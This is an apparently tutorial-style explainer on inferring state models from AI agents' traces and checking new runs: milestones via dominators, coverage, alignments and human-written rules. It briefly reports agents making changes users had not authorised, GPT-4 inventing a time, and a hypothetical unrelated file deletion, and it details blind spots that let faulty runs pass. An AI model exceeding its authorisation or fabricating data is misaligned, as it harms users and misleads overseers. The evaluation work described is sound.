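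Even a rule that can provably learn its own class may generalise in a surprising way. Zero-reversible languages, for example, can be learned from positive examples alone. In such a language, two beginnings that share one continuation share all continuations. In the coding example, "edit, test, commit" can follow both the start and "edit, test", so these two points must allow the same continuations. Commit alone can follow "edit, test", so it can also follow the start. The smallest zero-reversible language that contains the two traces therefore includes a run with only a commit.

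A tester needs to know which of these assumptions holds for the task. Last-activity merging is reasonable for a coding agent that cycles between editing and testing, but it is a poor choice for a payment that depends on a request made ten steps earlier. Before relying on a model, the tester can list some short runs that the model accepts but no training trace contains, and check whether they are correct.

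### The algorithms on agents' traces

Cho and colleagues compared the algorithms on twelve public datasets of agents' runs, which covered coding, web browsing, desktop software and customer service and contained between 184 and 8,337 traces each. They trained on 80% of each dataset and measured *replay fitness* on the rest. Replay fitness is the share of a new run's steps that the model can follow. These are the results on three of the datasets, with the number of states first and the fitness second:

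| Algorithm | SWE-agent (coding) | τ²-bench airline (customer service) | WebArena (web browsing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-activity merging | 25; 0.999 | 18; 1.000 | 25; 1.000 |
| Alergia | 35; 0.999 | 23; 0.999 | 149; 1.000 |
| K-tails, k = 1 | 75; 0.996 | 38; 0.973 | 25; 1.000 |
| K-tails, k = 2 | 333; 0.971 | 732; 0.773 | 164; 1.000 |
| RPNI | 59,510; 0.646 | 6,506; 0.844 | 382; 1.000 |
| EDSM | 1; 1.000 | 1; 1.000 | 1; 1.000 |

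Across all twelve datasets, last-activity merging produced models of 7 to 43 states, with a replay fitness of at least 0.997. The sizes follow directly from the number of symbols in each dataset, but the fitness shows that nearly every pair of consecutive actions in the new runs had already occurred in training.

EDSM had no negative examples, so it merged all its states into one, as the theory predicts. The resulting model had perfect fitness, but fitness alone is not enough to judge a model, because a model that accepts everything can follow every step of any run, correct or incorrect.

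By contrast, RPNI's models had more than 10,000 states on seven of the datasets, and the largest had 63,897. Cho and colleagues say this is because RPNI cannot safely merge states without negative examples. But RPNI as usually defined would merge everything if it had no negative examples, just as EDSM did. Their implementation also reached its 120-second limit on at least nine of the datasets, so those state counts are for unfinished models. They are better evidence of how large an unmerged tree becomes than of what RPNI would finally produce.

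In the k-tails results, too little merging made the model worse at following new runs. On the airline traces, raising k from 1 to 2 increased the model from 38 states to 732, and the share of steps it could follow in new runs fell from 97% to 77%. A checker that required every step to fit would raise many false alarms.

Cho and colleagues also tested what their model rejects. It rejected every random sequence of symbols and at least 99.9% of real traces with the steps shuffled. Those are easy cases, and small changes to real traces are more informative. On seven datasets they made one change at a time and counted how often the model could no longer follow the whole trace:

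| Change | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Insert a step | 90–100% |
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 93–100% |
| Replace a step | 77–100% |
| Delete a step | 61–98% |

Deletions matter most when checking agents, because a skipped confirmation or authorisation is a deleted step. The model also missed deletions more often than any other change, including 39% of those in customer-service traces for a telecom company. It misses a deletion whenever the steps on either side of the gap appeared next to each other somewhere in training. It also misses any deletion at the end of a run, because it lets a run stop anywhere. Some altered traces may still have been correct, so these miss rates are not exact rates of false passes.

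The models were trained on failed runs as well as successful ones, so they describe what the agents tend to do, and a run that fits them perfectly may still have failed. Whether such a model can help predict failure is a separate question from whether it accepts a run.

### Comparison with known correct behaviour

Replay fitness compares a model with more runs of the same kind. A stronger test compares it with a full description of correct behaviour, but an agent's task rarely has one. Krka and colleagues had such descriptions, written by hand as state machines, for nine Java libraries. They collected traces by running eight real applications that used the libraries, applied several learning algorithms, and compared the learned models with the state machines.

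They measured two things. *Precision* is the share of sequences generated by the learned model that the correct model allows. *Recall* is the share of sequences generated by the correct model that the learned one allows. Low precision is a sign of over-generalisation, and low recall means that the model would reject many correct runs. For k-tails, the averages over eight of the libraries were:

| | Precision | Recall |
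|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 95% | 34% |
| k = 2 | 98% | 33% |

The models seldom accepted invalid call sequences, but they rejected about two thirds of the valid ones. For a library that sends email, the learned model allowed only one message before the connection closed. A library that writes HTML let programs call its functions in any order, but k-tails accepted only 26% of the valid sequences because it had learned the call patterns of the applications that used the library.

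Over-generalisation was serious in a few cases. The average leaves out a file-transfer library on which another algorithm ran out of memory. On that library, k-tails had a precision of 61% with k = 1 and 96% with k = 2. For a fixed-capacity stack, even k = 2 merged a state of a stack that could hold one item with a state of a stack that could hold none, so the model allowed a stack to lose its capacity halfway through a run.

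The recall of 34% can't be compared directly with the fitness of 0.997 or more in the study of agents, because the two measure different things. Krka and colleagues counted a sequence as accepted only if the model allowed all of it, whereas a run with one impossible step in fifty can still have a replay fitness of 0.98. Their test sequences could also call, in any permitted order, the functions that the applications had used, even in an order that no application had shown. In the study of agents, the new runs came from the same agents doing the same kinds of task as in training. A model can do very well on that test and still raise a false alarm when an updated agent finds another correct route.

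Krka and colleagues left out results for k above 2 because models with longer tails merged less and lost recall without a notable gain in precision. Information about the program's internal state did help with recall. One of their algorithms first worked out which function calls the internal variables permitted and then refined the model with the traces. Its average precision was 99% and its average recall 75%. For the stack, it could tell apart two states with the same next two calls by using the number of items and the stack's capacity.

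## Which states must every correct run pass through?

The merged graph contains every state from the training traces, including optional ones such as a loading screen, so the learning procedure has to pick out the states that a new run must visit. Sharma and colleagues do this with dominators, which compilers use to work out which parts of a program always run before others.

### Dominators

A state d *dominates* a state s if every path from the start of the graph to s goes through d. Every state therefore dominates itself, and the start dominates every state. Cooper, Harvey and Kennedy's *A Simple, Fast Dominance Algorithm* traces the idea to Prosser, who used it in 1959 to prove that certain reorderings of a program's operations were safe.

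In the VS Code example, the merged graph has six states and these arrows:

- Start Menu → Launch
- Launch → Loading Screen
- Launch → Main Window
- Loading Screen → Main Window
- Main Window → Search Dialog
- Search Dialog → Results

We can test whether a state dominates Results by deleting it and checking whether any path still leads from the Start Menu to Results. If we delete the Main Window, no path is left, so the Main Window dominates Results. If we delete the Loading Screen, a path remains through the direct arrow from Launch to the Main Window, so the Loading Screen doesn't dominate Results.

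The deletion test needs a new search of the graph for each state. An iterative algorithm that Allen and Cocke published in 1972 finds the dominators of all the states together. It uses the fact that a path can reach a state n only through one of n's *predecessors*, the states with an arrow to n. Any other state therefore dominates n exactly when it dominates all of n's predecessors. If Dom(n) is the set of states that dominate n, then:

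Dom(start) = {start}

Dom(n) = {n} ∪ (the states that are in Dom(p) for every predecessor p of n)

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Set Dom(start) to {start}, and set Dom(n) for every other state to the set of all states.
2. Go through the other states and recompute each set with the formula, taking predecessors first where possible.
3. Repeat step 2 until a whole pass changes nothing.

The first pass gives these results for the VS Code graph. The last column shows each state's *immediate dominator*, the closest dominator other than the state itself.

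| State | Predecessors | Dominators | Immediate dominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start Menu | none | Start Menu | none |
| Launch | Start Menu | Start Menu, Launch | Start Menu |
| Loading Screen | Launch | Start Menu, Launch, Loading Screen | Launch |
| Main Window | Launch, Loading Screen | Start Menu, Launch, Main Window | Launch |
| Search Dialog | Main Window | Start Menu, Launch, Main Window, Search Dialog | Main Window |
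| Results | Search Dialog | Start Menu, Launch, Main Window, Search Dialog, Results | Search Dialog |

The Main Window has two predecessors, Launch and the Loading Screen. The Loading Screen dominates itself but not Launch, so it isn't in both predecessors' dominator sets, and the algorithm removes it from the Main Window's set. A second pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

A graph with loops can take more passes, because the algorithm has to process some states before their predecessors. Each state's set of dominators starts too large and shrinks towards the correct set. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, two states lead to each other. The first pass leaves one extra dominator in the set for one of these states, and the second pass removes it.

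This step takes very little time, far less than comparing the screenshots. Cooper and colleagues' version of the algorithm processed at least 50,000 states per second in their experiments, and ten traces of 30 states produce a graph of at most 300 states.

### Tracing back from the last state

Sharma and colleagues find the milestones by starting at the terminal state and repeatedly moving to the current state's immediate dominator until they reach the start. Starting from Results, they reach the Search Dialog, then the Main Window, Launch and the Start Menu. The Loading Screen is not the immediate dominator of any state, so the procedure never reaches it.

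The dominators of a single terminal state always form a chain like this one, with a fixed order. Suppose X and Y both dominate the terminal state. Take a path from the start to the terminal state that visits no state twice. It must go through both, so say it reaches X before Y. If another route led from the start to Y without passing through X, a run could take that route to Y and then follow the rest of the path to the end, missing X. That is impossible because X dominates the terminal state, so every route to Y must pass through X, which means X dominates Y. The same argument works for any two dominators, so a checker can look for the milestones in one order.

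With several terminal states, the chains can branch into a tree. Suppose a model was learned from two passing runs, one that goes from the start through an Export page to a download and another that goes through a Share page to a link. Sharma and colleagues' pseudocode combines the states from both chains, so its list includes both Export and Share, although neither run visited both. A checker that required every state on the list would reject both runs. A tester can avoid this by keeping a separate list for each terminal state.

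The pseudocode also never adds the terminal state to the set of essential states, although the VS Code example in the text counts its terminal state, Results, as essential. A run that skips the Main Window therefore covers four of five essential states if Results counts, and three of four if it doesn't.

### When required steps can come in either order

Sharma and colleagues extract the states that every path in the learned graph must visit. They describe these as states that "every successful execution must visit", which is the same thing if the paths in the graph are exactly the correct runs. But merging can add incorrect paths, and one of them may bypass a necessary state, which then stops being a milestone.

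Suppose an agent orders something from an online shop. It begins on the start page (S), has to fill in an address form (A) and a billing form (B), and finishes on a confirmation page (E). The shop allows the forms in either order, and the tester has two passing traces:

- S, A, B, E
- S, B, A, E

The merged graph has arrows from S to both forms, from each form to the other, and from both forms to E. It therefore contains the paths S-A-E, which skips billing, and S-B-E, which skips the address. This is the same kind of over-generalisation as the quote that ended in a payment. Because each form can be skipped in the graph, only S and E are milestones.

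A run that jumped from the start page (S) to the confirmation page (E) would then pass with 100% coverage and the right terminal state, because the milestone check ignores the arrows and looks only for the required states. A checker that followed the arrows would reject this run, since the graph has no arrow from S to E.

### When there are several ways to do a required step

Suppose users can log in to a mail program with a password or through single sign-on, where another service confirms who they are. One passing trace goes from the start page through the password page to the inbox, and the other goes through the sign-on page instead. Neither page is on both routes, so neither is a milestone. A run that reaches the inbox without a login because of a security fault therefore passes the check.

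The graph here contains only the two recorded routes, so merging has added no incorrect path. Neither login page is a necessary state, because a correct run can use the other one. Every correct run must pass through one login page or the other, but a list of single states can't express that.

### When a run returns to an earlier screen

An agent has to set the margins of a document before printing it. It goes from the start screen (S) to the document (D), opens the margins dialog (M), returns to the document and prints, which brings up a confirmation (E). The trace is S-D-M-D-E.

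If the learning procedure merges the two visits to the document, the graph has arrows from S to D, from D to M, from M back to D, and from D to E. The path S-D-E skips the dialog, so M is no longer a milestone, even though every training run visited it. A run that prints with the wrong margins can then pass.

A single training trace is enough to cause this. A model learned from one trace requires every state in it only if no screen occurs twice or the procedure treats each visit to a screen as a separate state. The problem is likely to be common in desktop software, where closing a dialog usually returns the user to the window that opened it. It also occurs in process mining. In *Handling Duplicated Tasks in Process Discovery by Refining Event Labels*, Lu, Fahland and colleagues point out that the same activity may occur at different stages of a process. An event log usually gives these occurrences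 the same name, so an algorithm that relies on names alone produces an imprecise model.

### What another trace can change

We can build a graph from any set of passing traces that all start in the same state and end in the same terminal state. Each arrow in the graph goes from one state to the state that immediately follows it in a trace.

*Every milestone occurs in every training trace.* Each training trace is a path through the graph from the start to the terminal state, and a milestone lies on all such paths.

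*If state equivalence stays fixed, an added trace can remove milestones but never create one.* The new trace may add states and arrows to the graph but removes none, so all the old paths remain. A state on every path in the larger graph must therefore be on every path in the smaller one, so it was already a milestone.

Adding traces therefore removes false requirements, such as a loading screen that appeared in the first trace but not in a later one. It can also remove true requirements. For example, the shop model requires both the address and the billing form after the trace S-A-B-E alone, but requires neither once the tester adds S-B-A-E, which is also correct.

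The second result depends on equivalences between screens staying fixed as traces are added. If a screen in a new trace resembles two different screens from earlier traces, the procedure may merge all three into one state, which can then become a new milestone.

If the merged graph has no loops, the milestones are exactly the states that all the traces share. Suppose that X occurs in every trace. Any other state must come always before X or always after it, because a state that came before X in one trace and after X in another would create a loop. Suppose also that some path from the start to the end avoided X. It would begin among the states before X and finish among those after X, so at some point it would have to follow an arrow straight from one group to the other. Every arrow joins two consecutive states in a training trace, but in that trace X would have to lie between them. So no such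 path exists, and X is a milestone.

In the VS Code example, the dominator calculation therefore gives the same five states that are marked "yes" in every column of the table of traces. When the graph does have loops, the calculation may remove some of the states shared by all the traces, but it can't add any. The shop and printing examples both have loops.

Removing a shared state is sometimes right. Suppose A and B were a cookie notice and a newsletter offer that happened to appear in both runs, in different orders. The traces would look the same as those with the address and billing forms, but dropping A and B would be right.

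### Ways to keep the lost requirements

Several other ways of choosing requirements avoid some of these losses. The table shows how each would handle three faulty runs: an order with no billing form (S-A-E), an inbox opened without a login, and a document printed without setting the margins (S-D-E).

| Method | No billing form | No login | No margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominators of the merged graph | accepts | accepts | accepts |
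| States found in every trace | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| "A before B" rules | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| One of a set | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Separate visits, then dominators | accepts | accepts | rejects |

#### States found in every trace

The simplest alternative, which needs no graph, is to intersect the traces, keeping only the states that occur in all of them. If the labels and the equivalence rule are right, the resulting list contains every necessary state, because every correct run visits those states.

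The required states may not always occur in the same order. The two shop traces visit the forms in opposite orders, so a checker can require both forms but not a fixed order. Intersection also keeps accidental requirements for longer. It would require the cookie notice and the newsletter offer until a passing run lacked them.

#### Rules about order

Synoptic, a tool from 2011 that builds models from programs' logs, looks for three kinds of rule that hold in every trace. Beschastnikh, Brun and colleagues, in *Leveraging Existing Instrumentation to Automatically Infer Invariant-Constrained Models*, define them as follows:

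- a Always Precedes b: whenever b occurs, a has occurred earlier.
- a Always Followed by b: whenever a occurs, b occurs later.
- a Never Followed by b: whenever a occurs, b does not occur later.

The rule "X Always Precedes E", where E is the shared terminal state, holds exactly when X occurs in every trace. Precedence rules therefore cover everything that intersection does. In the shop example, both "A Always Precedes E" and "B Always Precedes E" hold, so a run that skips either form breaks a rule.

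They can also express requirements that apply only to some runs. In the refund and quote example, only one of the two traces contains a payment, so neither intersection nor dominators can produce a requirement about payments. But the rule "request refund Always Precedes pay" holds, and it catches the run in which a customer asks for a quote and gets paid.

Research on automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, has finer versions of such rules. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) defines a *natural* ordering, which requires condition A to hold at some time before condition B. A *necessary* ordering requires A to hold immediately before B every time B becomes true, and a *greedy-necessary* ordering requires this only the first time. Suppose an agent gets an approval, makes a payment, returns to the menu and makes another payment.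 This run satisfies the natural and greedy-necessary orderings of approval before payment, but not the necessary one. If each payment needs its own approval, only checking the necessary ordering will reveal that the second approval is missing.

The drawback is the number of rules. Beschastnikh and colleagues describe a shopping-cart log with three traces and five kinds of event that yields 27 rules. One rule, that a valid coupon is never followed by an invalid one, holds only because no customer in the log tried both. A checker that enforced it would raise a false alarm when a customer used a valid coupon and then tried an expired one.

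#### One of a set

For the login problem, the model has to require at least one state from a set. Planners already do this with *landmarks*, which are conditions that must hold at some point in every plan. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a delivery task in which a box must fly to another city and two planes are available. The condition "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is a *disjunctive landmark*, although neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark by itself. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) uses landmarks to monitor an agent carrying out a plan, which is close to their use here.

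The equivalent for graphs is a *multiple-vertex dominator*. Teslenko and Dubrova (2015), in *A Linear-Time Algorithm for Finding All Double-Vertex Dominators of a Given Vertex*, define it as a set of states where every path goes through at least one member, and removing any member from the set would make this false. The password page and the sign-on page form such a set. Without the second condition, the set would still qualify if the help page were added, and a run could then satisfy the requirement by opening the help page.

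Testing a given set is easy. *Collectively dominance*, a 2017 discussion among LLVM compiler developers, describes cutting off all the states in the set and checking whether the target is still reachable. Finding all the sets is harder because there can be exponentially many. If there are three ways to log in, each with five pages of its own, picking one page from each way gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 different sets. Teslenko and Dubrova's algorithm finds all sets of two in linear time, but it works on circuit graphs, which have no loops. Richter and Westphal's planner discards sets of more than four facts and combines only facts of the same kind. The second restriction made more difference. A tester could similarly allow only sets whose pages are all of one kind, such as login pages or payment pages.

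Sets help less in the shop example. Every path in the merged graph goes through A or B, so the model can require one of the two forms, but S-A-E still passes. Sets don't help at all in the margins example, since its merged graph has a path straight from the document to printing.

Learned sets can also be accidental. If one training run shows a loading screen and the other shows an update notice at the same point, the model will require one or the other, and a run with neither will fail the check. A planner has a full description of the available actions and what each one requires, so the landmarks it derives hold for every possible plan, whereas a set learned from traces covers only the recorded routes. If a new run uses a third login page, the checker will raise a false alarm until a passing trace adds that page to the set.

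#### Separate visits

The printing example needs a graph that distinguishes the document before the margins dialog from the document after it. One way is to number the visits. The trace becomes S-D₁-M-D₂-E, which has no loop, so M is a milestone again.

Numbering visits can fail when runs visit the same state a different number of times. Suppose a second passing run opens a help page (H) before the margins dialog, giving the trace S-D₁-H-D₂-M-D₃-E. D₂ comes before the dialog in this trace but after it in the first. Merging the two traces therefore creates the path S-D₁-H-D₂-E, which skips the dialog, so M is again left out of the states that every correct run must pass through.

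Separating visits by what came just before them works better. If "document, reached from the margins dialog" is one state and "document, reached from anywhere else" is another, only the first has an arrow to E, and both traces pass through M. Synoptic splits states this way. It starts with one state for each kind of event and checks the graph against all the rules it has mined. If a path breaks a rule, Synoptic finds the state that joined parts of different traces to make that path and splits it by the preceding state. In the shopping-cart log, the check-out page appears both before and after a customer enters a coupon, and Synoptic separates the visits that follow a price reduction from the rest.

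Splitting affects milestones. To make the shop graph obey both "A Always Precedes E" and "B Always Precedes E", Synoptic would have to separate the two orders of the forms, which creates two copies of each form. Each copy lies on only one route, so none dominates E. A checker would have to require a run to pass through one of the two copies of each form.

None of these methods can determine from the traces alone whether a shared state is required, like a billing form, or incidental, like a newsletter offer, but a person usually can. A tester can compute both the milestones and the intersection, then review the states that appear only in the intersection. The shop example has two such states, and a tester can quickly see that both belong on the list. The tester still has to add each set of alternatives, such as the two login pages, because neither the milestones nor the intersection includes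 them.

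## How is a new run checked against the model?

Once the learning procedure has produced its milestones, the checker compares each new run with them. In Sharma and colleagues' pseudocode, the check has five steps:

1. Extract the sequence of states from the new trace.
2. List the milestones in order.
3. Match states in the trace to milestones, ignoring extra states.
4. Compute the coverage.
5. Compare the last state of the trace with the model's terminal state.

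The run passes if its coverage reaches the threshold and the last states match. If it fails, the checker returns the coverage, the matched and missing milestones, and an explanation.

Suppose a run of the VS Code task shows an update notice between the Main Window and the Search Dialog. All five milestones still appear in order, so the run passes. Suppose another run completes the search, but the agent then closes VS Code and the trace ends on the desktop. Its coverage is also 100%, but it fails because its last state is wrong. The explanation in the pseudocode contains only the missing milestones and the coverage. For this run it would show full coverage and no missing milestones, so a tester couldn't tell from it why the run failed.

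### Matching the milestones

Sharma and colleagues name the matching routine but don't give its details. Those details matter when a run skips a milestone, such as a run that goes A-C-D when the milestones are A, B, C and D.

A simple matcher looks for one milestone at a time and doesn't move on until it finds that one. It matches A and then searches for B until the trace ends, so it never counts C or D and reports 25% coverage.

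Another matcher finds the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of states that occurs in the same order in both sequences. Here that is A-C-D, so the coverage is 75%. To compute it, let L(i, j) be the largest number of matches between the first i states of the run and the first j milestones, with L = 0 if i or j is 0. Then:

L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1, if state i is equivalent to milestone j

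L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1), otherwise

For this run, the values are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the number of matched milestones. Sharma and colleagues give a running time proportional to the length of the run times the number of milestones, which is the size of this table. The waiting matcher needs only one comparison per state, so their running time suggests that they use something like the longest common subsequence. But a stated running time is only an upper limit, so they could still be using the waiting matcher.

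With a threshold of 100%, both matchers give the same verdict, because each reaches 100% exactly when the run contains all the milestones in order. But they can list different milestones as missing. When a run of the VS Code task skips the Main Window, the longest common subsequence gives the 80% coverage used earlier and reports one missing screen. The waiting matcher gives 40% and also reports the Search Dialog and Results as missing, although both are in the trace. With a lower threshold, the verdicts can differ too.

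*AndroidLens* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 571 long tasks on Android phones, uses a waiting matcher for milestones with a fixed order. It divides each run into segments of, for example, ten steps and asks GPT-4o whether the agent has reached the current milestone. If so, the search for the next milestone starts after the step where the agent reached it. If not, GPT-4o looks for the same milestone in the next segment. If the agent skips an ordered milestone, or GPT-4o overlooks one, the matcher counts none of the later ones. Measured progress is lower on longer tasks, which Cao, Wang and colleagues take to mean that agents typically complete only the initial milestones. This result partly follows from the matching rule, which can only credit ordered milestones in an unbroken series from the start.

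### Tasks with two correct endings

In the earlier example with two endings, a correct run can either export to a download or share a link. Sharma and colleagues' text treats this case differently from their pseudocode.

According to the text, a new run must match *a path* in the dominator tree. A correct export run matches the complete path of Start, Export and Download, so its coverage is 100%. The pseudocode, however, divides the number of matched milestones by the number in the whole tree. If both endings count as milestones, the run matches three of five, so its coverage is 60%. The pseudocode also assumes a single terminal state, so even with a lower threshold it would reject correct runs that reach the other ending.

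A separate list of milestones for each ending avoids both problems, but a run must then pass the coverage test and the terminal-state test on the same list. Otherwise, a run could pass by going through Export to the download and then jumping to the link without visiting the Share page.

### Recording the last state

The last recorded state isn't always the one the agent left. *A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that operate Android apps, notes that a pop-up may appear after the agent finishes and cover the part of the screen the check needs. A checker that compares screenshots would then raise a false alarm.

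Checking too late can cause a false pass. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, replays the reference solution to find the correct final state, and leaves the database in that state. If another program scores the run after the session has ended, it finds the reference solution's data instead of the agent's. In a test of this fault, the agent changed nothing and said goodbye, yet the run passed the database check. The recorder should therefore save the final state as soon as the run ends.

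### Missing steps and unfamiliar steps

Coverage and replay fitness measure different things. Coverage falls when a run leaves out a milestone, while replay fitness, the measure that Cho and colleagues use, falls when a run contains a step that the model can't follow. Treating each screen as a step, two runs of the VS Code task show the difference:

| Run | Coverage | Replay fitness |
|---|---|---|
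| Start Menu and Launch, then nothing | 2/5 = 40% | 2/2 = 100% |
| All five milestones, with five unfamiliar settings screens after Launch | 5/5 = 100% | 5/10 = 50% |

The agent in the first run stopped after two steps without doing the search, but both steps are in the model. Replay fitness doesn't penalise the early stop, because Cho and colleagues' model lets a run end anywhere. The agent in the second run did the task after a detour.

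These figures assume that when the model doesn't allow a step, the replay stays in the same state and tries the next step. This can exaggerate a small omission. If a run goes straight from Launch to the Search Dialog, the graph has no arrow for that step, so the replay stays at Launch. The graph has no arrow from Launch to Results either, so the replay fitness is 50%, although only one screen is missing.

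### Token replay and alignments

Process mining has fuller checks, which record both missing and unexpected steps. *Token replay* uses a *Petri net*, a diagram in which tokens move between places. An activity can happen only if each of its input places holds a token. It consumes those tokens and produces one in each of its output places. If a recorded activity lacks a token, the replay inserts one and carries on. Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, give this formula for the result:

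fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

Here c and p are the numbers of tokens consumed and produced, m is the number the replay had to insert, and r is the number left over at the end.

A Petri net can require two steps without fixing their order, which the merged graph in the shop example could not do. Suppose the start page (S) produces one token for the address form (A) and one for the billing form (B), and the confirmation page (E) needs a token from each form. For a run that skips billing, the replay gives:

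| Step | Consumed | Produced | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The replay inserts the token that E should have received from the billing form, and the token meant for the billing form is left over. The fitness is therefore ½ (1 − ¼) + ½ (1 − ¼) = 75%. The positions of the two tokens show that the run skipped B.

Token replay also checks whether a run ends in the net's final position. If it doesn't, *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020) explains, the run adds to the counts of missing and leftover tokens. One weakness is that inserted tokens can accumulate and allow later steps that the net should have blocked.

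*Alignments*, which Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, call the state-of-the-art technique, avoid this problem by looking for the path through the model that is closest to the run. For the run that skipped the Main Window, the best alignment is:

| Run | Start Menu | Launch | – | Search Dialog | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Start Menu | Launch | Main Window | Search Dialog | Results |

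The gap in the top row is a step that the model requires and the run lacks. An extra step in the run would leave a gap in the bottom row. If each gap has a cost of 1, this alignment has a total cost of 1. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) calculates fitness by dividing this total by the worst-case cost and subtracting the result from 1. In the worst case nothing matches, so the cost is 9, made up of 4 for the screens in the run and 5 for the shortest path through the model. The fitness is therefore 1 − 1/9, or 89%, compared with 50% for the simple replay.

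The costs don't have to be equal. Schwanen and van der Aalst note that leaving out some activities may be harmless while leaving out others may have dramatic effects. Coverage based on the longest common subsequence is a special case of alignment-based fitness. Suppose we align a run with a chain of n milestones, where each missing milestone has a cost of 1 and extra steps have a cost of 0. If the longest common subsequence has length L, the best alignment has a cost of n − L and the worst case has a cost of n. The fitness is 1 − (n − L)/n = L/n, which is the coverage.

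Finding the best alignment can be very slow for nets with parallel steps. But Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that it takes polynomial time if each step has one input place and one output place, and the number of tokens has a fixed limit. A merged graph of screens meets these conditions, since a run is in only one state at a time.

### Harmful extra steps

Because extra steps cost nothing, coverage can miss serious damage. Suppose an agent does the VS Code task but deletes an unrelated file on the way:

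Start Menu, Launch, Main Window, Delete Confirmation, Main Window, Search Dialog, Results

The run reaches all five milestones in order and ends on the right screen. Its coverage is 100%, so it passes.

An alignment that weights all deviations equally would show two extra screens, the Delete Confirmation and the second Main Window, and give a fitness of 1 − 2/12, or 83%. A run that opened and closed a page of release notes would get the same fitness. The deletion would lower the fitness more only if someone had given it a higher weight.

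Unwanted extra actions are fairly common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. Many of these runs involved deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%. In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent must not also comment on a linked internal ticket. The check compares every change the agent made with the changes the task allows. It doesn't measure how much harm an unauthorised change caused.

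Other checks compare the data itself. The benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a correct version prepared for the task, and rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the database before and after each run. The experimenters first damaged the data on purpose to make sure the comparison would detect the damage.

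A similar comparison of files would catch the deletion in the VS Code example, whatever appeared on the screen. But it would not show that an agent had read something private, or had changed a file and then restored it.

A tester could build a limited version of this check by recording which files the passing runs changed, then flagging changes to any other files in a new run. This would produce false alarms whenever a correct run wrote a new log file or temporary file.

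### Requirements that people write

An event that occurs in none of the passing runs may be forbidden or merely unnecessary. The runs don't show which, so someone has to supply that information. Several benchmarks for agents use human-written requirements, which can express things that a model learned from passing runs cannot.

#### Forbidden events

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) checks runs against milestones that two experts wrote for 1,032 test scenarios. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent must turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, and then send the message. The message database must also contain the right number and text. The checker matches the milestones to turns of the conversation as closely as it can while keeping the required order.

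The benchmark also has *minefields*, which are events that must not happen. If a run matches one, its whole score is zero. In one example, the agent can't complete the task because it can't find out the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, which the minefield prohibited. A learned model would not reliably catch this. If the agent declined the task in every passing run, a new run could make the forbidden calculation, then decline, and still reach every milestone.

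#### Conditions in words

A3 breaks each task into *essential states*, which people or a language model write as short statements. For a flight search, they include "Departure city is set to Beijing" and "Number of adults is set to 2". A language model judges from the screenshots which statements came true, and the score is the share that did. A statement can be true on many screens, including screens on a path through the app that nobody has recorded. To test a flight from another city, the tester only changes the city in the statement, whereas a model built from screenshots may need new passing runs.

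Chai and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote correct lists for all 30 tasks they examined, so writing them may take little manual work. But the check ignores order and counts a state even if the agent later undoes it. If the agent selects two adults and then changes the number back to one, the statement about two adults still counts as achieved.

#### Which order matters

AndroidLens marks whether milestones must occur in a fixed order. For example, an agent must check a schedule before telling someone about it, but can filter products by price and brand in either order. GPT-4o checks together for all the milestones in an unordered group.

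Passing runs don't contain this information directly. If the agent filtered by price first in every run, the learned model would require that order and reject a correct run that filtered by brand first. If the passing runs include both orders, the merged graph may require neither filter, as it required neither form in the shop example.

#### Rules about a whole run

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example:

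G(search → F cite)

G means "at every point" and F means "now or later", so the rule requires a citation after every search. Other rules limit the number of calls to a tool. A limit of zero deletions would catch the run that deleted an unrelated file, if the deletion was recorded in the trace as a tool call.

Rules can also refer to the data in a run, as in "the agent later writes back every file it reads". If the agent reads seven files in a new run, the rule applies to all seven, even if it read only three in every earlier run. A list of milestones has a fixed length, so it can't adapt to the number of files.

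Elkoussy and Perez's system can check some rules before a tool call takes effect and block the call if it would break one. It can't do this for a rule that requires something to happen eventually, because it may still happen at any point before the run ends. A missing milestone may also appear later, so checking coverage can't stop a harmful action in time.

The final score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. In one of Elkoussy and Perez's examples, the total weight is 46.5, so breaking a rule with a weight of 3 still leaves a score of 94%. A tester who wants any forbidden event to fail the run needs a separate test for it, or a rule like ToolSandbox's that sets the score to zero.

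#### The cost of writing rules

Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that experts have to write the rules for real use, and that they haven't studied what happens when the rules are wrong. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the experts' work by having a language model derive the checks from a written manual. In one example, the manual specifies when to take equipment from the warehouse and when to buy it. If the requested monitor is in stock, the check forbids the agent from creating a purchase order.

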